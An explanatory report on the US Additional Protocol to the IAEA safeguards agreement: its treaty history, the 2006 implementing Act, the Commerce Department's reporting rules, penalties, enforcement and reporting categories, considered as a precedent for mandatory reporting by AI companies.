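# Mandatory company reporting under the United States Additional Protocol, and its value as a precedent for AI companies

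## The treaty and the agencies that carry it out in the United States

The United States Additional Protocol is a treaty between the US government and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that checks that civil nuclear activity does not contribute to weapons programs. The two parties signed it on 12 June 1998, and it took effect on 6 January 2009. Under it, the US government sends the IAEA a yearly declaration about civil nuclear work in the country and lets inspectors visit some of the sites. Private companies, universities and mines do part of that work, and often only they know the details, so a 2006 statute and Commerce Department regulations require them to report to the government every year. The scheme is therefore a possible precedent for governments that want regular declarations from private AI companies.

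### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, declarations and inspections for civil nuclear material and activities. They rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

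The system works much like an audit. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and how that material moves between plants. Inspectors then check for themselves that these figures are accurate and that no material has gone to a forbidden use, according to the *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that collects company reports. Because these checks start from the government's own declarations, they don't cover undeclared plants.

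This weakness became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when the IAEA learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program at places outside routine inspection. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations noted in its report on the treaty, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), that some of the work had gone on close to declared facilities that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The IAEA responded first by making fuller use of its existing powers, starting in 1992. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, further measures proposed in 1995 needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a Model Additional Protocol to supply it. The Model is a template that gives the IAEA new rights in a country only after that country has brought its own version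 into force.

### What the Protocol added

The older agreements covered nuclear material. The Protocol also covers things a weapons program needs before it has much material, or alongside it: the manufacture of parts for centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), research on the nuclear fuel cycle, uranium mines, trade in specialized equipment, and a government's plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years. The government reports these in general terms. For a factory, it gives the scale of operations but no engineering detail.

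According to the Senate committee, even such thin information makes the early stages of a secret program much harder for a government to hide, and gives the IAEA a baseline against which to compare what it learns from other sources, including other member states. For example, countries declare their exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm that the goods arrived and to say where they are.

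Under the Protocol, inspectors may also visit places beyond the nuclear facilities they already inspected, including, in some circumstances, places that no declaration mentions. The treaty calls this "complementary access". But it forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so there are no routine rounds of these visits. Each visit needs a purpose, such as clearing up an inconsistency in what the government declared.

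### Why the United States accepted it

The NPT did not require the United States to do any of this, but the country had volunteered for safeguards once before. During the NPT negotiations, several industrial countries worried that safeguards would slow down their plants and expose their trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would be exempt. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to accept the same safeguards on American civil facilities, but not on weapons work. The Senate committee judged the offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

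The resulting safeguards agreement came into force in December 1980 and imposed little in practice. According to the bureau, the United States listed more than 200 facilities as eligible, but the IAEA did not have to select any of them and selected only about eighteen between 1981 and 2008. From 1993 until at least 2004, every inspection took place at the request of the United States, which wanted to put surplus weapons material under international monitoring.

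The same bargaining happened again in the 1990s, when countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States, as the NPT's strongest backer, to accept the Model Protocol too. It accepted the whole text and added two rights. One is the national security exclusion, which lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance from the arrangement. The other is an extra right to "managed access", which means using measures such as covering equipment or removing papers so that a visit can go ahead without revealing secrets.

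The implementing statute, the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, is Title II of *United States and India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006), a law that deals mainly with nuclear trade with India. In the Act's findings, Congress described American implementation as "completely voluntary" and justified it on the grounds that it "may encourage other parties" to the NPT, especially those without nuclear weapons, to conclude protocols of their own.

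This motive affects the purpose of the American declaration. In a country without nuclear weapons, the Protocol gives the IAEA some assurance that no undeclared nuclear activity exists. The administration told the Senate committee that this purpose does not apply to nuclear-weapon states, since everyone understands that they have large programs they will never declare. In an April 2002 letter to the IAEA's director general, the American ambassador in Vienna, Kenneth Brill, wrote that the United States expected inspectors to seek access mainly to improve their methods for use in other countries. Officials did not expect many visits. Susan Burk of the State Department still defended inspections in the United States, saying they served a "political purpose", as the Arms Control Association reported in *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*.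 When the United States ratified the Protocol, Peter Crail, an analyst at the association, called ratification "primarily a symbolic gesture" in *U.S. Ratifies the IAEA Additional Protocol*.

Linton Brooks, who then headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, testified in 2004 that he believed fewer states would have accepted protocols if the United States had not accepted a comprehensive one for itself. The number of protocols in force is consistent with that belief but does not prove it. Protocols were in force in 39 states in March 2004, and the American one brought the total to 89, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*. So 49 other states brought theirs into force in under five years, before the United States did. American ratification cannot have caused that growth, though the 1998 signature and later pressure from American embassies may have contributed.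 The total was 133 by the end of 2018.

### Ten years from signature to force

The Protocol is an agreement between a government and an international agency, and it puts no duty on a firm that makes reactor parts. But the government cannot keep its commitments without knowing what such firms do, and in the 2000s it did not know. *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security files with the White House budget office to justify its paperwork requirements, lists the gaps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear facilities and material, collected nothing on open-pit or underground uranium mines. An Energy Department survey of the uranium industry missed mines that had closed for good. Nobody collected information from the public on fuel-cycle research that used no nuclear material and no federal money.

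The government lacked the power to demand reports, penalize those who refused, or bring foreign inspectors onto private property, so Congress had to grant it. The treaty depended on this legislation, because under its terms it could enter into force only once the United States had notified the IAEA that it had met its statutory and constitutional requirements.

President George W. Bush sent the Protocol to the Senate on 9 May 2002, almost four years after signature. A draft of the implementing bill followed only in November 2003. The Arms Control Association reported that agreement among the agencies had been held up because the Defense Department worried about how far the oversight provisions went. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, supported the treaty and complained in February 2004 that some officials were still stalling. His committee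 approved the treaty 19 to 0 the next month, and the full Senate gave its consent on 31 March.

That consent came with two conditions. The president had to certify that rules for the national security exclusion and managed access would be in place within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, along with security and counterintelligence training at sensitive locations. He also had to certify that the agencies would finish their "site vulnerability assessments", studies of the risk that inspections would pose at particular sites, on a similar timetable. The Defense and Energy Departments had already carried out ten of these assessments in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 the administration was telling the committee that the assumptions behind them no longer held.

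The Act did not become law until 18 December 2006. On 4 February 2008, Bush signed *Executive Order 13458* (2008), which directed the agencies to write their rules. BIS issued its Additional Protocol Regulations (the Regulations) on 31 October 2008, and the NRC published its own on 23 December. Bush signed the instrument of ratification on 30 December. American diplomats deposited it in Vienna on 6 January 2009, as the White House announced that day in *Statement by Press Secretary Dana Perino* (2009). The protocol entered into force the same day, according to the IAEA. BIS had asked companies for their first reports by 1 December 2008, so the first domestic deadline fell about five weeks before the United States had an international duty to report.

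Most of the explanation for the last stretch of the delay comes from a former State Department official quoted in *Bush Issues Directive on Additional Protocol* (Arms Control Association, February 2008). The official said that as the agencies drafted their rules, the terms "grew more and more restrictive", mainly at the urging of the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Purely military facilities were already exempt, so the hard cases were places where military and civilian facilities stood side by side. The delay also made the Commerce Department doubt that the treaty would ever take effect. It did not want to spend scarce money on vulnerability assessments and managed-access measures that might never be needed, and this reluctance helped prolong the delay.

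This is one unnamed official's account, but it agrees with the conditions the Senate had set and with Lugar's complaints four years earlier. Industry plays little part in it, and only one respondent commented on the draft rules BIS published in July 2008. The long dispute was within the government, over what foreign inspectors might learn about defense work.

### Who collects from whom

The executive order divided the work among the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Justice, and the NRC, and directed each to issue any rules its part required. A presidential directive issued the same day put Commerce in charge of combining the results into one national declaration, according to the bureau's supporting statement.

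Commerce's Regulations apply to every person and location in the United States except those on a short list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security gives on its *U.S. Additional Protocol* page. The list excludes companies licensed by the NRC and licensees of "Agreement States", the states that have taken over part of the NRC's licensing work. It also excludes locations of the Energy, Defense and State Departments and of the Central Intelligence Agency, which are responsible for their own premises. A university laboratory that develops enrichment equipment without handling uranium would therefore normally be regulated by Commerce, and a licensed fuel plant by the NRC.

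Reporting is less divided among the agencies than legal authority is. NRC licensees fill in the same forms as other companies and mail them to the same Commerce Department office. For exports of listed equipment, the NRC makes the rule and BIS receives the reports, but BIS undertook to process them without reviewing their substance. All the reports then go into a national database that Commerce runs. The NRC lists Commerce, the Energy Department and itself as the database's sources.

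Companies, universities and mines send reports to the US government, which then sends a declaration to the IAEA. Officials sometimes blur the two terms (the NRC's page refers to companies making "declarations"), but a company's duty is to report to the US government, not to the IAEA. A declaration can omit information that was in the reports, because the government combines what it receives "less any information" to which it applies the national security exclusion, in the wording of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

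BIS distinguishes between a "location" and a "site" and publishes a separate handbook for each. A location is any place with reportable activity, such as a mine or a workshop that makes zirconium tubes. A site is the whole campus of a facility that the IAEA has selected for safeguards, with boundaries that the United States draws when it gives the IAEA the facility's design information. The operator of a location describes the listed activity, and the operator of a site must also supply a map and describe every building on the site, including buildings that have never held nuclear material. The IAEA must generally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, but two hours can be enough when inspectors who are already at a site for another inspection ask to see any other place there.

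## The statute that makes reporting compulsory

The Act makes it an offense to withhold a report that the Regulations require, and it sets the penalties, but it doesn't list the activities that companies must report. Congress left that list to the agencies, so a company has to read the Regulations to find out whether it must report, and what.

### How the duty is built

Section 211 of the Act directs the president to designate, by executive order, the agencies that will "issue or amend and enforce regulations" to carry out the Act and the Protocol. Section 241 makes it unlawful for any person "willfully to fail or refuse" to keep records or submit reports or other information that those regulations require, or to let the government see and copy a record. Congress defined "person" to include individuals, companies, universities, state governments and even foreign governments, so long as they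 are in the United States.

The executive order of February 2008, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, doesn't list the activities either. For companies outside the NRC's jurisdiction, only the Regulations list them.

Annex I of the Protocol lists activities such as making zirconium tubes, which hold the fuel in many reactors. BIS reproduced that annex as a supplement to the Regulations, which require anyone doing the listed work to report on it by 31 January of the following year. The Act makes this requirement enforceable. Section 241 makes it unlawful to willfully ignore the requirement, and section 242 sets the penalty.

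The main advantage of this arrangement is speed. The implementing bill took about three years to get from first draft to signature, while the Regulations went from draft to final rule in just over three months. The draft Regulations had required companies to report exports of listed equipment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). After a respondent worried that these reports would reveal sensitive details, such as the internal parts of enrichment equipment, BIS dropped the requirement and left the rule to the NRC. BIS made this substantial change without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Code shows no amendment to Section 241 since its enactment in 2006.

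The disadvantage is that an agency decides what conduct can send someone to prison. The Act sets no size below which a firm is exempt, and the phrase "other information" in section 241 is open-ended. BIS has used that phrase in the Regulations, which let it send a firm a "compliance review", a request for information to check whether the firm is reporting and keeping records properly. The firm has to answer.

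The agencies had less freedom over scope than the Act's wording suggests, because section 211 authorizes only regulations that implement the Act and the Protocol. The manufacturing list follows Annex I of the treaty, and the list of imported equipment follows Annex II. BIS could not have added coal mines or computer-chip factories. Diplomats in Vienna had already decided most of the scope, which left the agencies mainly to settle forms, deadlines and borderline cases. A law for AI companies that copied section 211 without a treaty would give the agencies much more freedom over scope, unless legislators set their own limits.

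Under a general law on federal paperwork, a federal agency also cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS therefore has to keep justifying its forms to that office, and if the approval lapsed, it could not penalize a firm for failing to fill them in.

### What "willfully" leaves unpunished

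Neither the Act nor the Regulations define "willfully". The U.S. Code shows that Congress had used the same phrase, "willfully to fail or refuse", in the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it was probably using that law as a model rather than setting a new standard.

The Supreme Court has interpreted "willfully" in other cases. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), which concerned a man who sold guns without a license, the Court held that a willful crime generally requires the defendant to have known that his conduct was unlawful, but not which law he was breaking. That distinction hardly matters for a failure to report, since a firm can't know that its silence is unlawful unless it knows that some rule requires it to report. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), a civil case about credit reports, the Court read the word more broadly, to include reckless disregard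 of the law. Section 241 is the basis for both civil and criminal penalties, so the broader reading might apply when BIS seeks a fine, and the narrower one when prosecutors seek a conviction.

On either reading, an honest mistake is not punished. Suppose a university's report omits a research project because the person filling in the form misread a category. The omission is careless but not willful. The Regulations require the university to send an amended report within 30 days of discovering the omission. If it discovers the omission and decides not to correct it, it commits a new, willful failure.

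A firm that has never heard of the rule is also fairly safe from punishment. If a small manufacturer starts making graphite for reactors without knowing that it must report this, it commits no crime, because it doesn't know it is breaking the law. It probably owes no civil penalty either, unless it was reckless, for example if its lawyer suggested checking the rules and its managers chose not to.

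Under the Act, not knowing about the reporting requirement would be close to a complete defense. Ignorance is a much weaker defense under export controls, which BIS also enforces. In a case described in Mondaq's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology*, BIS alleged that the manufacturer, Coastal, either had no formal compliance policies or did not know that it needed licenses for certain sales. BIS still imposed a civil penalty of $1.7 million, but suspended payment for a year because the company had limited means.

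The clearest violation is when a firm does nothing after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has told it about the duty to report. The government's letters are therefore important, because they inform firms that didn't know about the duty. A firm that receives a compliance review request has 30 days to answer and can get one extension of up to 30 more. BIS says that failing to respond "could lead to an investigation" of the firm's reporting and recordkeeping. In 2008, BIS expected to send about 25 of these requests a year and estimated that 129 locations and sites would have something to report.

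Firms can also write to BIS to ask whether a particular activity is covered. This is useful, but firms have some reason not to ask, because a firm that is told "yes" can no longer plead ignorance. A firm that suspects the answer and avoids asking also takes a risk, since a court might call that reckless.

The bigger difficulty is that BIS can write only to firms it knows about. The willfulness standard is most lenient toward firms the government has never contacted, whose reports would add the most to its knowledge. This is a real weakness in a scheme that Congress created partly because the government did not know who was doing fuel-cycle work. But the standard has a good justification. Many of these activities involve no nuclear material and need no nuclear license, so an engineering firm or a university department could easily do reportable work without any reason to look up nuclear regulations.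 Punishing it for not filing a form it had never heard of would be hard to defend, particularly under a treaty that the United States joined by choice.

### Fines, prison and court orders

In 2006 Congress set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 for each violation. Federal law requires agencies to raise their penalties with inflation, and the current maximum under the Act is $39,106 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. (The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online text of federal rules.) The Commerce Department publishes these adjusted amounts in a separate part of the code, and the enforcement part of the Regulations still lists $25,000, as shown in eCFR's *Enforcement* (2008).

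That amount took effect on 15 January 2025 and applies to penalties the department assesses after that date, even for older violations (eCFR, *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*). It would normally have risen again in 2026, but the adjustment depends on price data for October 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce because of a government shutdown. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

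The criminal penalty is a fine under the federal criminal code, up to five years in prison, or both. The government can seek it in addition to the civil penalty or instead of it. The same criminal penalty applies to a missing report and a blocked inspection.

Under section 242, each day that a person continues to obstruct a visit by inspectors counts as a separate violation, so the maximum civil penalty grows daily. Congress wrote no such rule for failing to report. Suppose that one firm willfully blocks an authorized visit for 30 days, while another willfully files its annual report 30 days late, on 2 March instead of 31 January. The first firm faces a maximum of $1,173,180, and the second a maximum of $39,106. The second firm's maximum would be the same if it never filed that year's report.

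The Act doesn't explain the gap, but a plausible reason is that what inspectors come to see at short notice may have changed a week later, whereas a late report usually has the same content as one filed on time. The gap was wider in the chemical weapons law, where the maximum penalties are now $48,119 for obstructing an inspection and $9,624 for a reporting or recordkeeping violation. By that comparison, Congress took reports more seriously in 2006 than in 1998.

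Repeated violations can lead to larger total fines. Five missing annual reports would presumably count as five violations, with a maximum fine of $195,530, and ignoring a compliance review would add a sixth. These sums are still small for a large company, and would be small for any leading AI developer under a law with the same limits. By comparison, BIS can impose up to $374,474 for a single violation of the Export Controls Act.

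The penalty a company risks also depends on which agency regulates it. Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensees report under the commission's own rules. The commission can impose up to $372,240 per violation, per day, on anyone who violates the Atomic Energy Act or a regulation issued under it (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). If it treated a licensee's missing report as such a violation, a 30-day delay could cost the licensee as much as $11,167,200, while a firm under Commerce's jurisdiction would face $39,106 for the same delay.

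Section 243 may provide the most useful power for getting a report, and it involves no fine. It lets the head of a designated agency ask a federal district court to stop a violation or to compel "any action required by or under" the Act or the Protocol. The clause on compelling action doesn't contain the word "willfully", so BIS could seek an order even against a firm that had merely overlooked the rule. The firm would then have to report or risk contempt of court. This considerably softens the effect of the willfulness standard, because the government can compel a report even when it can't punish the failure to file one, though it still has to find the firm first.

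### From a letter to an appeal

A civil case starts with an investigation by BIS. If BIS believes that a firm has violated the Act, it sends a "letter of intent to charge", which describes the allegations and gives the firm a set period to contact it about a settlement. Most of the pressure to settle comes at this stage, before there is a formal complaint.

If the firm doesn't respond in time, the director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement can issue a "Notice of Violation and Assessment". This formal complaint sets out the alleged violations, the essential facts, the legal provisions and the largest penalty the firm could face. BIS files it with an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the executive branch, and sends it to the firm by certified mail or courier.

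The firm then has 15 business days to request a hearing, and 30 calendar days from that request to answer the complaint. Another section of the same rules describes the first deadline as 15 calendar days, so a cautious firm would use the shorter one. The judge will treat any allegation the firm doesn't deny as admitted, and the firm generally loses any defense it leaves out of its answer. If it neither requests a hearing nor answers, the Secretary of Commerce or another designated official signs a final order against it.

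Hearings normally take place in private in Washington. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, but the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply. BIS must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation more likely than not occurred. In setting the penalty, the judge considers how serious the violation was, whether the firm has a history of violations, and whether it can pay and stay in business. The Act also requires the judge to consider how culpable the firm was and whether it had an internal compliance program. The Regulations omit those two factors from their list, but a regulation can't override the statute.

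The judge's decision is a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce or a designated official, who has 60 days to change or cancel it. If the official does neither, it becomes final. The firm then has 30 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals for the District of Columbia or for the place where the violation occurred. If the firm neither appeals nor pays, the government can sue to collect the penalty with interest, and the firm cannot contest the penalty in that suit.

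A firm and BIS can settle at almost any point, but the settlement covers only the civil case. BIS has no authority over criminal charges, which the Justice Department handles, so a firm that settles could still be prosecuted.

### The enforcement record

There appears to be no published penalty under the Act. The narrative of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes 53 completed administrative enforcement actions, with civil penalties of about $108 million, and criminal convictions of 65 individuals and companies. The narrative covers export controls and related trade rules and doesn't mention the Additional Protocol.

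That alone is weak evidence, because the report takes its headings from the export control statute, and a small treaty case might not fit under any of them. BIS's website would be a better test. Under the Regulations, BIS must post every notice of violation, settlement agreement and final order there, including the draft notices in cases that settle early. But a firm that sent in its missing report after a phone call or a letter would leave no public record.

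An absence of penalties could mean that nearly everyone reports, or that a reminder is enough for those who don't. It could also mean that BIS rarely looks for violations, or that willfulness is too hard to prove. BIS's incentives make it at least believable that it rarely looks. The Office of Export Enforcement, which would bring a case under the Act, also handles much larger cases. In 2025, for example, Cadence Design Systems agreed to a $95 million penalty for exporting chip-design software and hardware to restricted parties in China. The office would have little to gain from spending months on a missing report when the penalty is at most $39,106. The Regulations invite anyone who learns of a violation to contact the office, but few people outside a firm would know that it owed a report.

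## Which firms and universities must report, and what they disclose

A firm or university must report if it does certain kinds of work, regardless of its size or industry. The Regulations cover four kinds of civil activity connected with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium through enriching it and using it in a reactor to treating the spent fuel. The table splits research into two rows because its reporting rules depend on the government's role in the work.

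| Activity | What counts | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Research with government involvement | Work on any stage of the fuel cycle, without nuclear material | AP-3 |
| Research without government involvement | Enrichment, reprocessing and some waste processing, without nuclear material | AP-4 |
| Manufacturing, assembly and construction | 15 listed activities | AP-5 |
| Uranium mining and ore concentration | Hard-rock mines and plants that concentrate ore physically | AP-6 |
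| Imports | Listed equipment and materials, when BIS sends a request | AP-14 |

BIS has kept these categories since 2008. The August 2026 text in eCFR's *Reporting requirements* still contains a mistake that also appears in the 2017 edition. It directs firms with nothing new to report to submit Form AP-16, a blank continuation sheet, instead of AP-17, the form BIS designed for them.

The Regulations don't cover some government premises. *General Information and Overview of the Additional Protocol Regulations (APR)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a laboratory that a contractor operates for the Energy Department as a government location, so the contractor doesn't report to BIS. But it treats a building that a company rents from the department as private if the company decides for itself what to do there. That company must report to BIS if its work is on the list.

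### Research and the government's part in it

The research rules apply only to work that uses no nuclear material. That term covers plutonium, uranium-233, enriched uranium, and any uranium or thorium in the form of metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate, but not ore. A laboratory that experiments on uranium gas is therefore outside these rules, though it will normally need a license from the NRC or a state regulator.

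To be reportable, the research must also be "specifically related" to developing a process or system for one of seven stages of the fuel cycle:

- conversion, which turns uranium into the chemical form that the next step needs
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are test assemblies that sustain a chain reaction at very low power
- reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel
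- the processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233

The word "specifically" keeps the category from covering much of engineering. A company that develops a better pump seal for the chemical industry in general isn't doing fuel-cycle research, even though the seal might end up in an enrichment plant.

Research on any of the seven stages counts if the federal government funds it, specifically authorizes it, controls it, or has someone carry it out on its behalf. Otherwise, only research on enrichment, reprocessing and the waste processing counts, and the waste work must involve separating elements from each other, so repackaging waste for storage doesn't qualify.

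BIS doesn't explain why private research gets the shorter list. The reason is probably that enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps that can produce material for a bomb, so a private project on either would interest the IAEA much more than one on reactor cooling. Private research was also one of the areas where the government lacked information.

A company that pays for its own experiments but runs them under a federal agency's control falls in the government category, and must report work on any of the seven stages. The common name "funding test" is therefore slightly misleading, as are the labels "publicly funded" and "privately funded" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Summary of Additional Protocol Declaration and Complementary Access Provisions* (2008). The Regulations also set no minimum share of federal money, so on their wording a small grant toward a large project is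 enough to put it in the government category.

A start-up designing a small reactor with only its investors' money does not have to report its design work, because reactors are on the full list of fuel-cycle stages but not on the shorter list for private research. If it accepted an Energy Department grant toward the design, it would have to report the project on Form AP-3.

The start-up could also have to report one part of its project but not the rest. Some reactor designs include equipment that separates uranium or plutonium from the used fuel so that the reactor can use it again. Research on that equipment counts as reprocessing research, which the company must report on Form AP-4 even if all the funding is private. If the company makes its own control rods for a prototype, it must report that manufacturing too.

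The Regulations don't define "specifically authorized", so its meaning is uncertain. A reactor company that needs an agency's approval to run a particular test could argue that the agency has approved only the test's safety and has not authorized the research. That seems the more natural reading, because otherwise almost any regulated research would count as government research, but the company would be wise to ask BIS.

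### What the research exemptions leave out

The Regulations exempt theoretical and basic scientific research. They also exempt research on industrial uses of radioisotopes, on medical, agricultural and hydrological applications, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance. These exemptions apply regardless of who funds the research.

Research on improving the maintenance of fuel-cycle equipment is exempt from reporting, but research on operating the equipment safely is not. Some research fits both descriptions. For example, a sensor that detects worn bearings in an enrichment plant before they fail would improve maintenance and also make the equipment safer to operate. The Regulations don't settle whether research to develop such a sensor must be reported.

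The basic research exemption is the one that matters for most university laboratories. Suppose an engineering department has an Energy Department grant to test whether a new carbon-fiber composite could survive inside a gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas in a thin-walled cylinder. The wall moves at about 300 meters per second or more, so the cylinder must be very strong for its weight. The researchers spin empty cylinders until they break, so they use no nuclear material.

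The university must report this project. The tests are meant to develop a part for an enrichment machine, so they are not basic research, and because a federal grant funds them, the university must use Form AP-3. Without the grant, it would still have to report, since private research on enrichment is also reportable, but it would use Form AP-4. If the same department were studying why composites crack under stress, with no particular machine in mind, it would not have to report.

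The version of Form AP-3 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report Handbook for Locations* lists "Gaseous Diffusion" twice among its boxes for enrichment methods and has no box for gas centrifuges, apparently by mistake. Form AP-4 has a box for centrifuges. On AP-3, the university would presumably tick "Other" and write in "centrifuge".

It is harder to tell whether theorists must report than whether experimenters must. Suppose a physicist uses a computer to model the separation of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. Enrichment raises the share of one isotope. In her first year, she works out how gases of different masses separate in a spinning cylinder and publishes equations that hold for any gas. She has nothing to report, because this is theoretical research.

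In the second year she uses the model to find the rotor shape and gas flow that would enrich uranium most efficiently. This work is reportable, even though she has never worked with a centrifuge. According to the bureau's instructions for Form AP-3, reportable research includes "computer modeling" that extends theoretical knowledge into a fuel-cycle application. The form also has a box for "Theoretical Analysis" among the levels of a project, which implies that some theoretical work must be reported.

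If she has no government support, the form is AP-4. Its instructions don't mention computer modeling, but they contain the same test of whether work extends theory into an application, and the form has the same box for theoretical analysis. So the result should be the same.

Whether she must report depends on the purpose of her model. If she were modeling how to separate isotopes of some other element for use in hospitals, she would not have to report, both because medical applications are exempt and because the definition covers only the enrichment of nuclear material. But research often shifts over months from general questions toward a particular use. BIS gives no rule for deciding when that shift has happened, and a university may not be able to identify a clear turning point.

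### The manufacturing list

A manufacturer must report if it does any of the 15 listed activities, regardless of who its customers are or where its money comes from. Seven of the activities concern enrichment equipment, including centrifuges, laser systems and the porous filters used in gaseous diffusion. The other eight cover items such as heavy water, reactor control rods, and machines that chop up spent fuel.

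The technical definitions make many cases easy to decide. A "hot cell", for example, is a shielded room where people handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Building one is reportable if the cell, or a group of connected cells, has a volume of at least six cubic meters, equipment for remote operation, and shielding equivalent to at least half a meter of dense concrete.

It may be unclear who should file a report. The duty to report falls on whoever engages in the activity, but the owner, operator or a senior manager of the location is responsible for submitting the report. If a contractor builds a hot cell inside a customer's laboratory, the duty and the responsibility for submitting could fall on different companies.

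Zirconium tubes show how the thresholds work. Manufacturers make fuel tubes from zirconium because it absorbs few neutrons. Hafnium, a metal that occurs with it in nature, absorbs many, so producers of reactor-grade zirconium have to take nearly all the hafnium out. The tubes are on the list only if they meet three conditions:

- The manufacturer specially designed or prepared them for use in a reactor.
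- They contain less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium by weight.
- The quantity exceeds 500 kilograms in any period of 12 months.

A company that makes 41,300 kilograms of such tubes a year must report this on Form AP-5, but a company that makes zirconium pipes for chemical plants doesn't have to report, because it didn't design them for reactors.

The reporting threshold applies to any 12 months, not just the calendar year, so a small producer has to be more careful. If a workshop makes 300 kilograms of reactor tubes between July and December 2025, another 300 kilograms between January and June 2026, and then stops, neither calendar year's output reaches the 500-kilogram threshold. But the workshop made 600 kilograms in the 12 months to June 2026, so it should report.

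The entry for manufacturing centrifuge rotor tubes has no minimum quantity. Under the instructions for Form AP-5, a maker of fewer than ten items must give the exact number, with 2, 4 and 9 as examples. If the university with the carbon-fiber cylinders makes its own test cylinders, and they fit the technical definition of a rotor tube, it appears to owe a manufacturing report in addition to its research report.

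Nuclear-grade graphite is the entry on the manufacturing list most likely to surprise someone. Some reactors use graphite to slow neutrons down, and it must be very pure because traces of boron would absorb them. The list defines it by purity (impurities equivalent to less than five parts per million of boron) and density (more than 1.50 grams per cubic centimeter). The separate import list covers graphite only if it is for use in a reactor and exceeds 30 metric tons for one recipient country in 12 months, but the manufacturing entry has neither condition.

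So a firm that makes very pure graphite for semiconductor furnaces may meet the definition even if it sells nothing to the nuclear industry. It could reasonably argue that it falls outside the category, because the Regulations describe the whole category as "civil nuclear-related manufacturing" and its own business isn't nuclear-related. But relying on that argument without asking means taking a small risk to save very little work.

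### Mines and imports

The mining rules apply to hard-rock mines, which extract uranium in solid form, and to plants that concentrate the ore by physical means such as sorting. Plants that concentrate uranium chemically come under the NRC's rules and use a different form. So do operations that dissolve uranium underground and pump up the liquid, unless they have workers underground.

A mine's operator must report every year while the mine is operating or suspended, meaning that it has stopped producing but could start again. Once a mine is closed-down, meaning that it can no longer operate, the operator reports the closure once and then no longer has to report on it. Operators never had to report mines that had closed permanently before 2008.

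Form AP-6 and the Regulations use "closed-down" in different senses. The form's choices are "Operating", "Closed-down" and "Decommissioned", and its instructions define a closed-down mine as one that is not operating but not fully decommissioned. An owner who has paused production for two years because of low prices would tick "Closed-down" on the form, but under the Regulations the same mine is suspended. If the owner then reads in the Regulations that closed-down mines report only once, it may stop reporting a mine that it should still report every year. This would probably be an honest mistake, and so not punishable, but the national declaration would be missing a mine that could reopen.

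Unlike the other activities on the list, imports don't require a company to work out for itself whether it must report. A company that imports equipment listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear export controls, has to report under these rules only if BIS writes to it. BIS does so after the IAEA has asked about a shipment.

The company then uses Form AP-14 to confirm where the equipment is and when it arrived. If nothing came, it enters "not received". This could be the most useful answer to the IAEA, since it would mean that equipment another country declared as an export to the United States never reached its intended recipient.

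### How much a report reveals

Every initial report starts with Forms AP-1 and AP-2. On Form AP-1, an official of the company or university certifies that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. Form AP-2 lists the location's address, its latitude and longitude to the second, and contacts for a possible visit by inspectors. These contacts must be reachable by telephone at any hour, and BIS doesn't accept voicemail or an answering service.

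The reports contain little technical detail. For the university's centrifuge project, a report would give the title, the building and perhaps the room, the start date and expected end date, the fuel-cycle stage, and the level of the work, such as experimental or prototype. It would also include a brief description and the objective. BIS's example of the detail it wants, "design and testing of an induction-coil nuclear fuel pellet sintering oven", shows what the project is about but would not help anyone build the oven.

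The university would not have to disclose the recipe for its composite, the speed at which the cylinders broke, or whether the tests succeeded. The Bureau of Industry and Security's supporting statement on the forms lists this as a protection for business secrets, since the United States must declare only the location and a general description of research, without details or results.

Forms AP-3 and AP-4 both require more than a location and a general description. The organization must name every other sponsor and collaborator, American or foreign, with addresses, and any foreign organization that owns all or part of it. For research with government involvement, it must also name the main federal agency and a contact there. The US government therefore learns more from the reports than the treaty obliges it to tell the IAEA.

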